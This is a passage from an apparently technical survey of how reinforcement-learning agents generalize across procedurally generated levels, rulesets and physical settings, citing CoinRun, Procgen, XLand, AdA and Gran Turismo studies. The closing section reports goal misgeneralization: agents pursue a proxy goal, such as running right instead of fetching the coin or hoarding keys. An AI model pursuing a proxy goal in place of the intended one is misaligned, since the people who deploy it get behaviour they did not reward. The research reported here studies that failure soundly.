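Researchers keep training and test levels apart by training agents on a fixed list of seeds and drawing test seeds from the rest or from the full set. CoinRun has $2^{32}$ seeds (about 4.3 billion), so a randomly drawn test level is very unlikely to be one the agent has practiced.

### How many levels are enough?

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, or on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The table shows the percentage of levels completed by agents with a basic three-layer network and by agents with a deeper one.

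| Training levels | Basic network, training levels | Basic network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 93 | 76 | 98 | 91 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

Agents trained on 100 levels almost mastered them but failed a third of new levels. This gap closed as the number of training levels grew, and the deeper network needed far fewer levels to close it.

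Other games need more levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only the squares around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones. Agents trained on 64,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 98% of new ones.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. The researchers attribute this to the mix of difficulties, since easy levels can teach skills that help with harder ones. More variety can therefore make training easier, although in the box-pushing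 task, randomizing over the full range from the start prevented the robot arm from learning anything useful.

Another test shows how misleading a training score can be. The agents met the levels in a fixed order and moved on only when they succeeded. In most games they became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

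For routine comparisons, the Procgen team recommended training on 500 levels for 200 million steps, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in an easier version. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the 200-level version as common practice, and *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) treats both as the standard protocol. Researchers still use Procgen to compare algorithms, for example in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The protocol provides too few levels by design, so a poor score does not show that varied training has reached its limit.

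### Uncertainty in a fully visible level

Part of the gap is ordinary overfitting, which also affects image classifiers. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, identify a further cause specific to tasks with several steps. In one of their examples, an agent must name the garment in a picture. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. The picture fully determines the answer.

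Suppose that for a new picture, the agent's training supports "shirt" with 80% confidence and "coat" with 20%, and that it can make up to 20 guesses. It could follow one of three policies:

- Always guess "shirt". A fifth of the time this loses all 20 points, so the average loss is 4.
- Guess at random each time, with no memory. The best probabilities are two thirds for "shirt" and one third for "coat", in proportion to the square roots of the confidences. The average loss is 0.8.
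- Guess "shirt", then "coat" if that fails. The average loss is 0.2.

The agent is certain of the answer on the training pictures, so all three policies guess correctly on the first try. Training therefore doesn't favor the third policy, even though it does much better than the others on new pictures. When Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on this kind of task with a standard algorithm, it repeated its first wrong guess indefinitely.

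They call the underlying problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one in which the agent cannot see everything relevant. "Epistemic" means that the missing information is something the agent has not learned, even if it is in plain view. If $\mathcal{D}$ is what the agent experienced in training, many environments $M$ are consistent with $\mathcal{D}$. Given a correct prior over environments, the expected return on new levels is

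$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J(\pi, M)\big]$$

This has the same form as the domain randomization objective, but the distribution represents what remains uncertain after training rather than the designers' choice. As before, the best policy generally needs memory.

A policy that is never the best in training can still be the best on new levels. In another of their examples, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters, either by reading a map or by peeking through windows. Once the robot has learned the training zoos' maps, reading them works every time in those zoos, while peeking works 95% of the time in any zoo. Training therefore favors the map, but if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to peek in new zoos. Training in more zoos reduces this problem by improving the robot's map reading.

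The argument may help explain an earlier CoinRun result, in which making the agent's actions more random during training on 500 levels helped it on new levels more than several standard remedies for overfitting did. Ghosh and colleagues warn that indiscriminate randomness can still fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation.

LEEP trains four policies on different samples of the training levels. It penalizes them for disagreeing with a combined policy that gives weight to any action at least one of the four favors. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three Procgen games and matched it in a fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network, a decline that LEEP avoided.

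### Choosing which levels to practice on

Random generation can waste practice on levels that are trivial or impossible. Several methods instead look for levels with high regret, which is the agent's shortfall from the best possible return in that level. The sim-to-real gap is the same shortfall measured in the real environment.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate regret by comparing two agents. Their method, PAIRED, repeats these steps:

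1. A network designs a level by placing the starting point, the goal and the walls.
2. The agent that the researchers want to train, called the protagonist, tries the level several times. A second agent, the antagonist, does the same.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The protagonist trains to reduce this number, while the designer and the antagonist train to increase it.

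If a level is impossible, both agents score zero and the designer gains nothing. If quick solutions earn more, the designer gains most from the easiest levels that the protagonist still fails. The levels therefore tend to get harder as the protagonist improves.

The researchers tested the protagonist on human-designed mazes, with 50 trials in each. It solved one of the hardest, the Labyrinth, in 40% of trials and another in 18%. An agent trained on randomly placed blocks solved neither, and an agent trained against a designer that tried to lower its return solved them in 10% and 0% of trials. On easier layouts, random placement worked well. Randomly placed blocks rarely form corridors, so much of PAIRED's advantage on the mazes probably came from producing such structures.

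*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that changes to PAIRED, such as rewarding all three networks for more varied choices, raised its performance to that of methods that replay useful levels. The best known of these methods, prioritized level replay, has no designer network. As Güzel, Jackson and colleagues describe it in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), the program generates random levels and scores each by how far off the agent's predictions of future reward were. It stores the levels and alternates between new and stored ones, favoring stored levels with high or out-of-date scores. Güzel and colleagues applied the idea to seven Procgen games, inside a simulator that a neural network had learned from recorded play.

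In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) cast doubt on whether methods for selecting training levels reliably beat random sampling. They built a simulator in which wheeled robots use laser range readings to find a goal. When four robots had to navigate at once, the leading selection methods did no better than random sampling.

To find out why, they took 2,500 single-robot levels, spread evenly from those the agent always failed to those it always solved, and calculated the scores that the methods use in place of regret. True regret is usually unavailable because calculating it requires the best policy for every level. One common score did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and rose slightly with the agent's success rate. Another correlated weakly with how much the agent could learn, but was so noisy that solved levels often ranked alongside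 useful ones. The agents were therefore spending much of their practice on levels they had already mastered.

Rutherford and colleagues propose a simpler score. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p(1-p)$$

Learnability is 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never solves. The program runs the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. In the default setup, half of the training levels come from this collection and the rest are new random levels.

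Selecting levels by learnability outperformed random sampling and the earlier methods in all four test environments, but in some of them the advantage was mainly on difficult levels. With a single robot, every method solved about the same share of levels on average. The researchers then gave each agent ten attempts at each of 10,000 solvable levels and retested it on the levels where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first round would not count against it. Selection by learnability was clearly better in the retest.

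An idealized version of regret, which used the true failure rate, $1-p$, and only solvable levels, did about as well. This suggests that regret itself is a reasonable guide but that the usual estimates of it are poor. The learnability score applies only to deterministic tasks with a clear success or failure, and measuring the success rate $p$ takes extra simulation. With any of these scores, a method can select only levels that the generator can produce.

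### Levels from a different generator

The level-count experiments used one generator for both training and testing. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on generated levels of four arcade games and tested them on five human-designed levels of each game, with the same rules. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum, using whichever of two training methods did better on the hardest generated levels.

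| Game | New generated levels, hardest setting | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63 | 64 |
| Zelda | 66 | 29 |
| Frogs | 57 | 0 |
| Boulderdash | 28 | 14 |

The skill carried over fully only in Solarfox, and that result comes from a single trained agent. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, the agent won more than half of the generated levels but none of the five human-designed ones. One of those five has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four look more like some of the generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues could not fully explain why the agent failed there too.

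*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, May 2026) compares generators more systematically. The researchers trained a wheeled robot to reach a goal using a laser scanner. One generator scattered obstacles in open space, one built mazes, one joined random points with irregular passages, and one assembled layouts such as warehouses and caverns from tiles. The researchers trained four specialist policies on one generator each and a fifth on all four, then tested every policy on 1,000 maps per generator. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

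| Trained on | Scattered | Mazes | Passages | Tiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The policy trained on scattered obstacles almost never failed on new maps of that kind, but it crashed in 97% of mazes because it drove straight at the goal. The policy trained on mazes transferred much better, succeeding on 85% of the scattered maps, though in open space it sometimes overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

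Training on all four generators barely reduced performance. The combined policy scored within half a percentage point of every specialist or beat it, even though it had the same total amount of practice as each specialist and so only about a quarter of its episodes came from any one generator. Jestel and colleagues conclude that variety of generators is the most important factor in generalization. But the combined policy's 91.5% was measured on new maps from the same four generators it trained on. The specialists' scores on generators they didn't train on are better evidence of how a policy would do on an unfamiliar generator, and they range from 3% to 99%.

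Information about the particular map also made a large difference. In a second experiment, a similar policy trained on all four generators solved 70% of mazes. Adding memory raised this to 81%. Giving the policy directions along a route that a planning program computed from the map raised it to 99%.

On a real robot, the combined policy found its way through an arena with tables, traffic cones and footballs. In a maze-like course, it drove into the same dead end twice and failed to reach the goal. The policy with memory entered that dead end once, briefly explored another, and then drove to the goal.

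### The same rules in every level

Heist, one of the Procgen games, resembles the room with two keys. The player must reach a gem behind locks of up to three colors, and each key opens the lock of its own color. The generator moves the walls, keys and locks, but never changes which key opens which lock.

If training uses only 200 seeds, every other Heist level is outside the training range, but the same generator produces all of them, so new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. The average score on new levels estimates the average return $J(\pi)$ that domain randomization maximizes, with the generator's distribution as $p(\xi)$. A level in which the blue key opens the yellow lock has probability zero under $p(\xi)$, so an agent's ability to solve such levels has no effect on this average. A high score on new levels is therefore not evidence that the agent can cope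 with a changed rule.

Another Procgen game, Plunder, comes closer to varying a rule. The player must sink enemy ships and spare friendly ones. The generator chooses which types of ship are enemies in each level, and a picture in the corner of the screen shows the enemy types. Practice can teach an agent to check the picture, which should help with new combinations of ships as long as the picture remains accurate.

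Even when the rules stay the same, testing an agent on new levels may not show which goal it has learned. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to reach the coin and one that has learned only to run right can get the same score.

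## Can the rules themselves be varied in training?

In Heist, each key always opens the lock of its own color, but a program that generates levels can also generate rules. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) provides a free grid world with generated rules that turn objects into other objects. For example, a blue pyramid and a purple square might become a red circle as soon as the agent puts them next to each other. Under another ruleset, putting them together might do nothing.

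### How a program writes a ruleset

The program works backward from a goal:

1. It picks a goal at random, such as getting a red circle next to a green circle.
2. For an object that the goal needs, it creates a rule that makes this object out of one or two others. It can then create rules that make those objects, and so on, which produces a tree with the goal at its root. Some branches stop early, and the program supplies the object directly.
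3. It adds distractor rules, which use up objects from the tree and produce nothing useful, and distractor objects, which do nothing.
4. At the start of each attempt, it scatters the starting objects over the grid at random.

Each object in the tree exists only once, so a distractor rule can use up something the agent needs and make the goal impossible to reach until the next attempt. In the main experiments, the agent receives neither the goal nor the rules. It sees only the squares around it and can carry one object at a time.

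Nikulin and colleagues generated four collections of at least a million rulesets each. A goal with two objects needs up to two rules on the first level of the tree, four on the second and eight on the third, which gives the totals in the last column.

| Collection | Levels of rules | Most distractor rules | Most rules in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 9 |
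| High | 3 | 4 | 18 |

This variety comes from 70 objects (seven shapes in ten colors) and 11 kinds of condition that can trigger a rule. In three of them, the agent holds an object, the agent stands next to an object, and two objects are next to each other, respectively. The other eight are versions of "next to" that specify a direction, such as directly above. A single kind of condition allows about 164,000 rules in which two different objects must be next to each other and a third kind of object replaces them. There are 2,415 possible pairs and 68 possible replacements for each pair.

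### One ruleset, several attempts

In one of Nikulin and colleagues' examples, the grid contains a blue pyramid, a purple square, a green circle and a yellow circle. The goal is to get a red circle next to the green one, but there is no red circle yet. The agent has to put the pyramid next to the square, which turns them into a red circle, and then carry the red circle to the green one. If it puts the square next to the yellow circle instead, it triggers a distractor rule and can no longer reach the goal.

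An agent that doesn't know the rules can only experiment. The four objects form six pairs, of which one makes the red circle, one is the dead end and four do nothing. If the agent tries pairs in random order until something changes, and has time to try them all, it has a 50% chance of hitting the dead end first.

Researchers therefore group several attempts, called trials, into one episode. The objects go back to the start after each trial, but the ruleset stays the same and the agent keeps its memory. If we erased that memory after every trial, the agent would face the same 50% risk each time and hit the dead end in an average of 12.5 trials out of 25. With its memory intact, it hits the dead end at most once, and half the time it never does. Nikulin and colleagues also limit the length of each trial (507 steps on a 13-by-13 grid) so that an agent cannot try everything again each time.

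The ruleset is thus the hidden parameter $\xi$, and the agent needs a policy with memory. Training rewards the network for experimenting in early trials if this raises the return in later ones.

### XLand: new goals under fixed physics

XLand-MiniGrid is a small, fast imitation of XLand, a system that DeepMind never released. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version of XLand, a three-dimensional world with ramps, platforms and movable objects. A task consists of a layout, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. A goal combines simple relations, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see the opponent". A world of nine by nine tiles has more than $10^{16}$ possible layouts. With up to three options per goal and three relations per option, there are more than $10^{37}$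 two-player games.

XLand varied the agents' goals and which other agents were present, but it never changed the physics. Each agent received its goal as an input.

Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to be useful for training, so the program tested each proposed task by running the agent on it ten times and also running a player that acted at random. It accepted the task only if the agent seldom scored highly but nearly always beat the random player, and the random player scored poorly. The program also adjusted these thresholds during training.

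Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 1,678 combinations of world and game not used in training, each with seven different sets of co-players. The agent earned some reward in 95% of the resulting tasks. The rest were impossible even for people. Some, for example, required the agent to make an uncooperative opponent hold an object. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference level calculated from the best mixture of earlier agents.

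They also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent's average return on these was 585, out of a conceivable maximum of 900. Some of the failures match gaps in the training worlds. In one task, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach its target, but it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a place the agent could not escape, so it had never had a reason to avoid one.

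The agent sometimes did better when a task differed from the training worlds. In another hand-made task, the target stood on a platform with no ramp leading up to it, which the world generator never allowed in training. In the episode the researchers describe, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed by chance against the platform. It then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this could be a general fallback behavior, in which the agent moves objects around when it has not found a way to reach its goal. But the agent failed when it had to build several ramps.

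In a separate test, the researchers replaced the goal partway through an episode. The agent did almost as well as a copy that started fresh with the new goal. But it received the new goal as an input, so it did not have to discover that the goal had changed.

### AdA: rules that the agent has to discover

Varying hidden rules proved harder at first. In Alchemy, a test from 2021, an agent uses potions to transform stones, and the hidden rules that determine what the potions do change from one episode to the next. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) report in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* that an agent with memory did only marginally better than a random heuristic. Inspired by Alchemy, they added similar rules to XLand and trained an agent called AdA on the result.

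Each new rule has a condition, such as a yellow sphere being near a black cube, and a list of products. When the condition holds, the products replace the objects involved. The task generator links one to four rules into a chain that leads to the goal, and adds dead ends and up to ten distractor objects. It also hides some of the information about the rules, which can be a whole rule, one of the objects, or the relation that triggers the rule. The agent still receives its goal. This scheme allows at least $10^{40}$ tasks, and the researchers drew a pool of 25 billion for training.

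An agent often can't tell from the starting scene which rules apply. The AdA project's website, *Human-Timescale Adaptation*, shows four tasks designed to show this. They have the same layout, objects and number of hidden rules, so they look identical to AdA at the first step, and it can tell them apart only by acting.

AdA trained in episodes of one to six trials, with each trial lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The researchers chose its tasks by prioritized level replay, but scored each task only by the agent's prediction errors in the last trial. A good agent is still experimenting in earlier trials, so large errors there do not mean it has much left to learn.

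The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator. The researchers checked that no test task had the same combination of goal and rules as a training task, and they used new layouts. They measured scores relative to a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. As the number of trials increased, AdA's score in the last trial rose on more than 80% of the tasks, with an especially large gain from one trial to two. Its score with a single trial matched that of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to use several trials did not make it worse at the first.

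In one hand-made task, AdA had to hold a black cube, but the world contained none. One hidden rule made a black cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroyed objects that the agent needed. With one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and either made the cube or destroyed the objects it needed. With more trials, it went to the correct objects and combined them more efficiently. After eight trials, it did nearly as well as the copy that had trained on the task.

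Bauer and colleagues also gave 30 hand-made tasks to 100 people who had first practiced on 23 other tasks. Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the human players, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. "Human timescale" refers only to the time AdA needed within a new task. AdA first trained for 100 billion steps, and the whole process took about five weeks on 64 specialized chips.

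AdA failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. When they showed AdA a demonstration in the first trial, it generally did better in the remaining trials than it did without one, even though it had never trained with demonstrations. But early tests suggested that human demonstrations could not make up for the limits of the training tasks.

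Further experiments showed that the adaptation depended on the network's memory and on the selection and number of training tasks. An ordinary recurrent network did not learn to adapt in this world. AdA uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which can directly access a store of earlier activity. A recurrent network with a similar store did almost as well. Drawing training tasks uniformly, instead of selecting useful ones, gave much worse results. As with game levels, a larger sample from the generator improved performance on new tasks from that generator. Networks of the same size scored higher when trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks than on a pool of 200 million.

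The number of trials in training also affected how long AdA could keep improving. It improved for up to 13 trials, about twice as many as it had trained with, but no further. When it trained with up to 24 trials per episode and had a longer memory, it could keep improving through episodes of more than half an hour.

### Results on open versions

Nikulin and colleagues (2023) had less success with hidden rules at a smaller scale. They trained a recurrent network on each of their four collections for 10 billion steps, then gave it 25 trials on each of 4,096 test tasks. Its performance was far from optimal, particularly on the harder tasks. Training on the "high" collection for a trillion steps, ten times as long as AdA's main training run, did not help much, so too little training was probably not the main problem. AdA's results suggest that the recurrent network itself may have been an obstacle,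 but the two systems differ in many other ways.

Hidden information was only part of the difficulty. In another experiment, the agent received the goal and the full set of rules, and trained on 65,536 tasks from the "medium" collection. On new tasks, it learned to solve simple rulesets, though not in the fastest way, but scored close to zero on at least a fifth of the tasks. An agent that knows every rule may still be unable to plan and carry out a long chain of steps.

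In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a model to adapt by training it on recordings of other agents learning. They trained agents on nearly 29,000 individual tasks and stored the complete learning history for each task. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. If the transformer can continue the pattern of improvement on a new task, it can get better at that task without any change to its weights.

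Training a transformer on recordings of other agents worked to a limited extent. A transformer trained on 10,000 tasks from the "trivial" collection made 500 attempts at each of 1,024 new tasks, and its average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. The agents that produced the recordings had finished at about 0.9 on their own tasks. The "trivial" collection contains no rules that transform objects, so the transformer had to discover only the goal. A transformer trained on the main set of recordings improved faster but reached a similar level. It struggled with tasks that needed several rules, even tasks it had trained on. A second method, which learns to predict the best action from a sample of experience, failed even on the simplest tasks.

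### Generated physics and games for language models

*Kinetix* (2024) builds two-dimensional physics tasks out of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. One task might involve a walking machine and the next a simple vehicle, so the agent has to control mechanisms it has never seen. The laws of motion stay the same, and the goal is always to bring a green shape into contact with a blue one without letting the green shape touch a red one. Kinetix therefore varies the machinery much more than the robotics projects did, but it does not vary the rules the way AdA's generator does.

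Researchers can also train language models on games with reinforcement learning. In *Stratagem* (April 2026), training on several games gave the best results on 6 of 9 benchmarks. This is evidence that reasoning practiced in games can transfer to other problems, but it doesn't show how a model responds when a rule it relies on stops being true. A model could become better at mathematics through game training and still fetch the yellow key after the lock has changed. To measure this, researchers would have to let the model learn a game, change one of the rules without saying so, and record how long the model takes to adjust its play. Tools such as *PlayTrain* (September 2026), which makes games with altered dynamics, could supply the games for such an experiment. Tests that give language models counterintuitive hidden rules come closer to it.

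### New combinations and new kinds of rule

Training over rulesets can prepare an agent for the change in the room with two keys. In XLand-MiniGrid, the original rule might be that a yellow key next to a gray square produces a star. After the change, the key must be blue. The generator could produce either rule, even if neither was in the training sample and nobody had thought about keys in particular. An agent that has learned to try objects and remember the results would switch to the blue key once the yellow one failed. Designers do not need to list every ruleset in advance, because the generator's parts can be combined into millions of them.

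But they do have to supply the parts. Another of NovGrid's changes makes the pick-up command work only when the agent gives it twice. None of XLand-MiniGrid's 11 conditions counts how often something has happened, and none of its rules changes what a command does. So however many of its rulesets an agent practices on, it will never meet one in which repeating a failed command helps. Training gives the agent no reason to try the command again, and it may even learn that a failed command is not worth repeating.

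Whether a rule is a new combination or a new kind depends on the language used to express the generator's rules. NovGrid's door that needs two keys would be a new kind of rule if written as a single rule, because no XLand-MiniGrid rule takes three objects. It could be approximated with two rules in sequence, one that combines the yellow and blue keys into a green key and one that opens the door with the green key. A richer language turns more changes into combinations of known parts, but it also makes the space of tasks larger and probably harder to learn, much as wider physical ranges did for robots.

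Tests on generated rulesets mostly measure how well agents handle new combinations of familiar elements. AdA's 1,000 test tasks combined goals and rules in ways absent from training, but the same generator built them from the same shapes, colors and relations. Its 30 hand-made tasks required some unusual behavior but also used XLand's system of rules. Good scores on these tasks are strong evidence that an agent can discover hidden rules of a familiar form, but much weaker evidence that it can discover rules of an unfamiliar form.

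Nikulin and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing an agent on new kinds of rules, but their test used new kinds of goals. They trained the agent on three kinds of goals: holding an object, standing next to one, and getting two objects next to each other. Then they tested it on other kinds, such as getting one object directly above another. The agent did much worse on these than on its training tasks in all four collections, even the one without any rules. The new goals were similar to the training goals; "directly above", for example, is a stricter form of "next to".

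A stronger agent might have lost less performance, since this one did poorly on many tasks even when the kinds of goal were familiar. AdA's use of demonstrations shows that an agent can sometimes benefit from a kind of experience that its training never included. A habit of trying things and remembering what happened might also carry over, at least partly, to new kinds of rules. AdA's failure on the tool task is evidence against this, but it is only one task.

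A simple, direct test would be to remove one kind of condition, such as "directly above", from training and then test the agent on rulesets that need it. Nikulin and colleagues instead kept every kind of rule in both training and test, and they expected that removing some would probably have widened the gap.

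## What happens just outside the trained range?

An agent can leave its training range in two ways. A feature that varied in training can take a more extreme value, as when a robot that practiced with loads of up to 5 kilograms has to carry 7. Or something that stayed constant throughout training can change, as when the yellow key stops working.

A value outside the trained range may do little harm at first. In the motor example with a gain of $k = 1$, each step multiplies the error by $1.2 - b$, where $b$ is the motor strength. If training drew $b$ between 0.5 and 2, a motor with $b = 2.1$ is just outside the range, and its error still shrinks by 10% a step. At $b = 2.3$ the error grows by 10% a step. The two motors give similar results after one step, but after 20 steps the error has fallen to 12% of its original size with the first and grown almost sevenfold with the second. The same policy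 can therefore seem to decline gradually or fail abruptly, depending on how long the episode lasts and whether we measure the error or count failures.

### More extreme values

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested agents inside and outside a range of physical settings on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had a fixed version with default settings, a random version that drew two or three physical parameters from intervals around the defaults, and an extreme version that drew all of them from just outside those intervals. For a one-legged hopping robot, the default motor power was 0.75. The random version used values from 0.6 to 0.9, and the extreme version used 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.9 to 1.1.

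The study compared two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with two methods meant to improve generalization. EPOpt first trains on all episodes and then only on the 10% with the lowest return, which brings it close to worst-case training. RL² uses a recurrent network whose memory lasts for two episodes in the same variant, so that it can adapt. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

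| Algorithm | Trained and tested on fixed | Trained and tested on random | Combined score outside training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | 22 | 30 | 21 |

The last column is the geometric mean of three success rates. Two come from agents trained on the fixed version, and only the third comes from agents trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one. Packer and colleagues do not report that third rate separately, but a high combined score implies a minimum for it, because neither of the other two rates can exceed 100%. A2C's combined score of 94% on the pole-balancing task means that its agents trained on the random version succeeded in at least 82% of extreme episodes. For the pendulum task, the same calculation gives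 at least 74%. On these two tasks, the agents kept most of their skill outside the trained range.

Low combined scores are less informative. With the hopping robot, PPO succeeded in 40% of episodes within the random range, and its combined score was 10%, which could mostly reflect the agents that never trained on any variation.

A variant can be far from the training range without being difficult. On one task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the standard algorithms scored higher outside the range than inside it. The extreme version included many light cars with strong engines, which climb the hill easily.

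The standard algorithms mostly did better than the specialized ones. EPOpt improved PPO on the three tasks with continuous actions but usually failed to learn when combined with A2C. RL² often failed even in the fixed version, so its scores reflect how hard it was to train more than the value of memory. The recurrent policies that pushed a puck and turned a block show that recurrent networks can work well.

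Varied training also made a simulated two-legged runner lean forward and take shorter, stiffer steps, which slowed it down but helped it recover after falling on its face. A gait like this can plausibly help in settings somewhat outside the trained range, because it doesn't depend on exact values.

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, provide a cleaner test, because all their agents trained on varied settings. In one experiment in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they varied a single car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of the defaults during training. They then tested each policy on a grid from 50% to 150%, where 320 of the 441 settings lay outside the training range.

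The paper's method, SPARC, trains two policies at once. An expert policy receives the car's true settings and condenses them into a short code. A second policy learns to predict that code from its recent observations and actions, and only the second policy drives in the test. An earlier method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), trains the two policies one after the other. For comparison, an "oracle" policy receives the true settings even during the test.

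In a second experiment, the researchers ranked the game's roughly 500 cars by how unusual their combinations of mass, dimensions, type of drive and other features were. They trained on the most ordinary 80% and held out the rest. The table shows the percentage of settings or cars with which each policy completed a lap.

| Policy | Power and mass outside the range | Grand Valley, ordinary cars | Grand Valley, unusual cars | Nürburgring, ordinary cars | Nürburgring, unusual cars |
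|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 98.8 | 100 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 81.9 |
| Recent history | 98.3 | 99.7 | 92.6 | 97.5 | 86.7 |
| RMA | 99.2 | 99.8 | 97.1 | 88.0 | 78.0 |
| SPARC | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 95.9 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 99.3 | 100 | 90.9 | 99.3 | 89.6 |

These are averages over three training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. When only power and mass changed, even the policy without memory almost always completed a lap. RMA's failures clustered in one corner of the grid, where the car was very light and its engine very strong. The ratio of power to mass may explain this, since two moderately extreme values can combine into a much more extreme ratio. In training the ratio never exceeded 1.67 times the default, but in that corner it reaches 3 times the default.

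The unusual cars caused larger losses, especially on the Nürburgring. A lap there is 25 kilometers, five times as long as at Grand Valley, so a poorly controlled car has more chances to crash.

The oracle's results are the most surprising. It did very well with ordinary cars, but at Grand Valley it completed laps with fewer unusual cars than any other policy. On a third track, a short rallycross course, it completed laps with 85% of the unusual cars, while every other policy did so with at least 99%. The oracle had an accurate description of each car, but knowing the variant doesn't help an agent that hasn't learned what to do in it. The descriptions of unusual cars were probably unlike any the oracle had received in training, and a network's response to such inputs can be erratic.

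A policy can often work somewhat outside the range a feature covered in training, as in Hamed and colleagues' finger-spinning task, but a test at moderate distances from that range may miss the corner of the parameter space where the policy fails.

### Features that never varied

Grooten and colleagues also tested a change that they had not varied in training. Gran Turismo's developers sometimes adjust the game's physics, and the researchers ran their old policies on a new version, using the unusual cars. SPARC still completed laps at Grand Valley with more than 95% of those cars and was only slightly slower, while the other policies got noticeably worse.

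The researchers did not know exactly what the update had changed. Its effects may have resembled those of switching to a different car, which SPARC had learned to respond to. A change that was not part of training can still have effects similar to those seen in training, as with the bag of chips under the puck.

A change is more dangerous when it breaks a connection that always held in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

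Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent remains competent in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one that earned reward in training. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will often touch it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the training and found that the agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage could come just from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

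Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the coin mattered to the agent. PPO learns to predict future reward as well as to choose actions. The agent's predictions were highest at the end of a level, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

In another experiment, they adapted Heist so that any key could open any chest and the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

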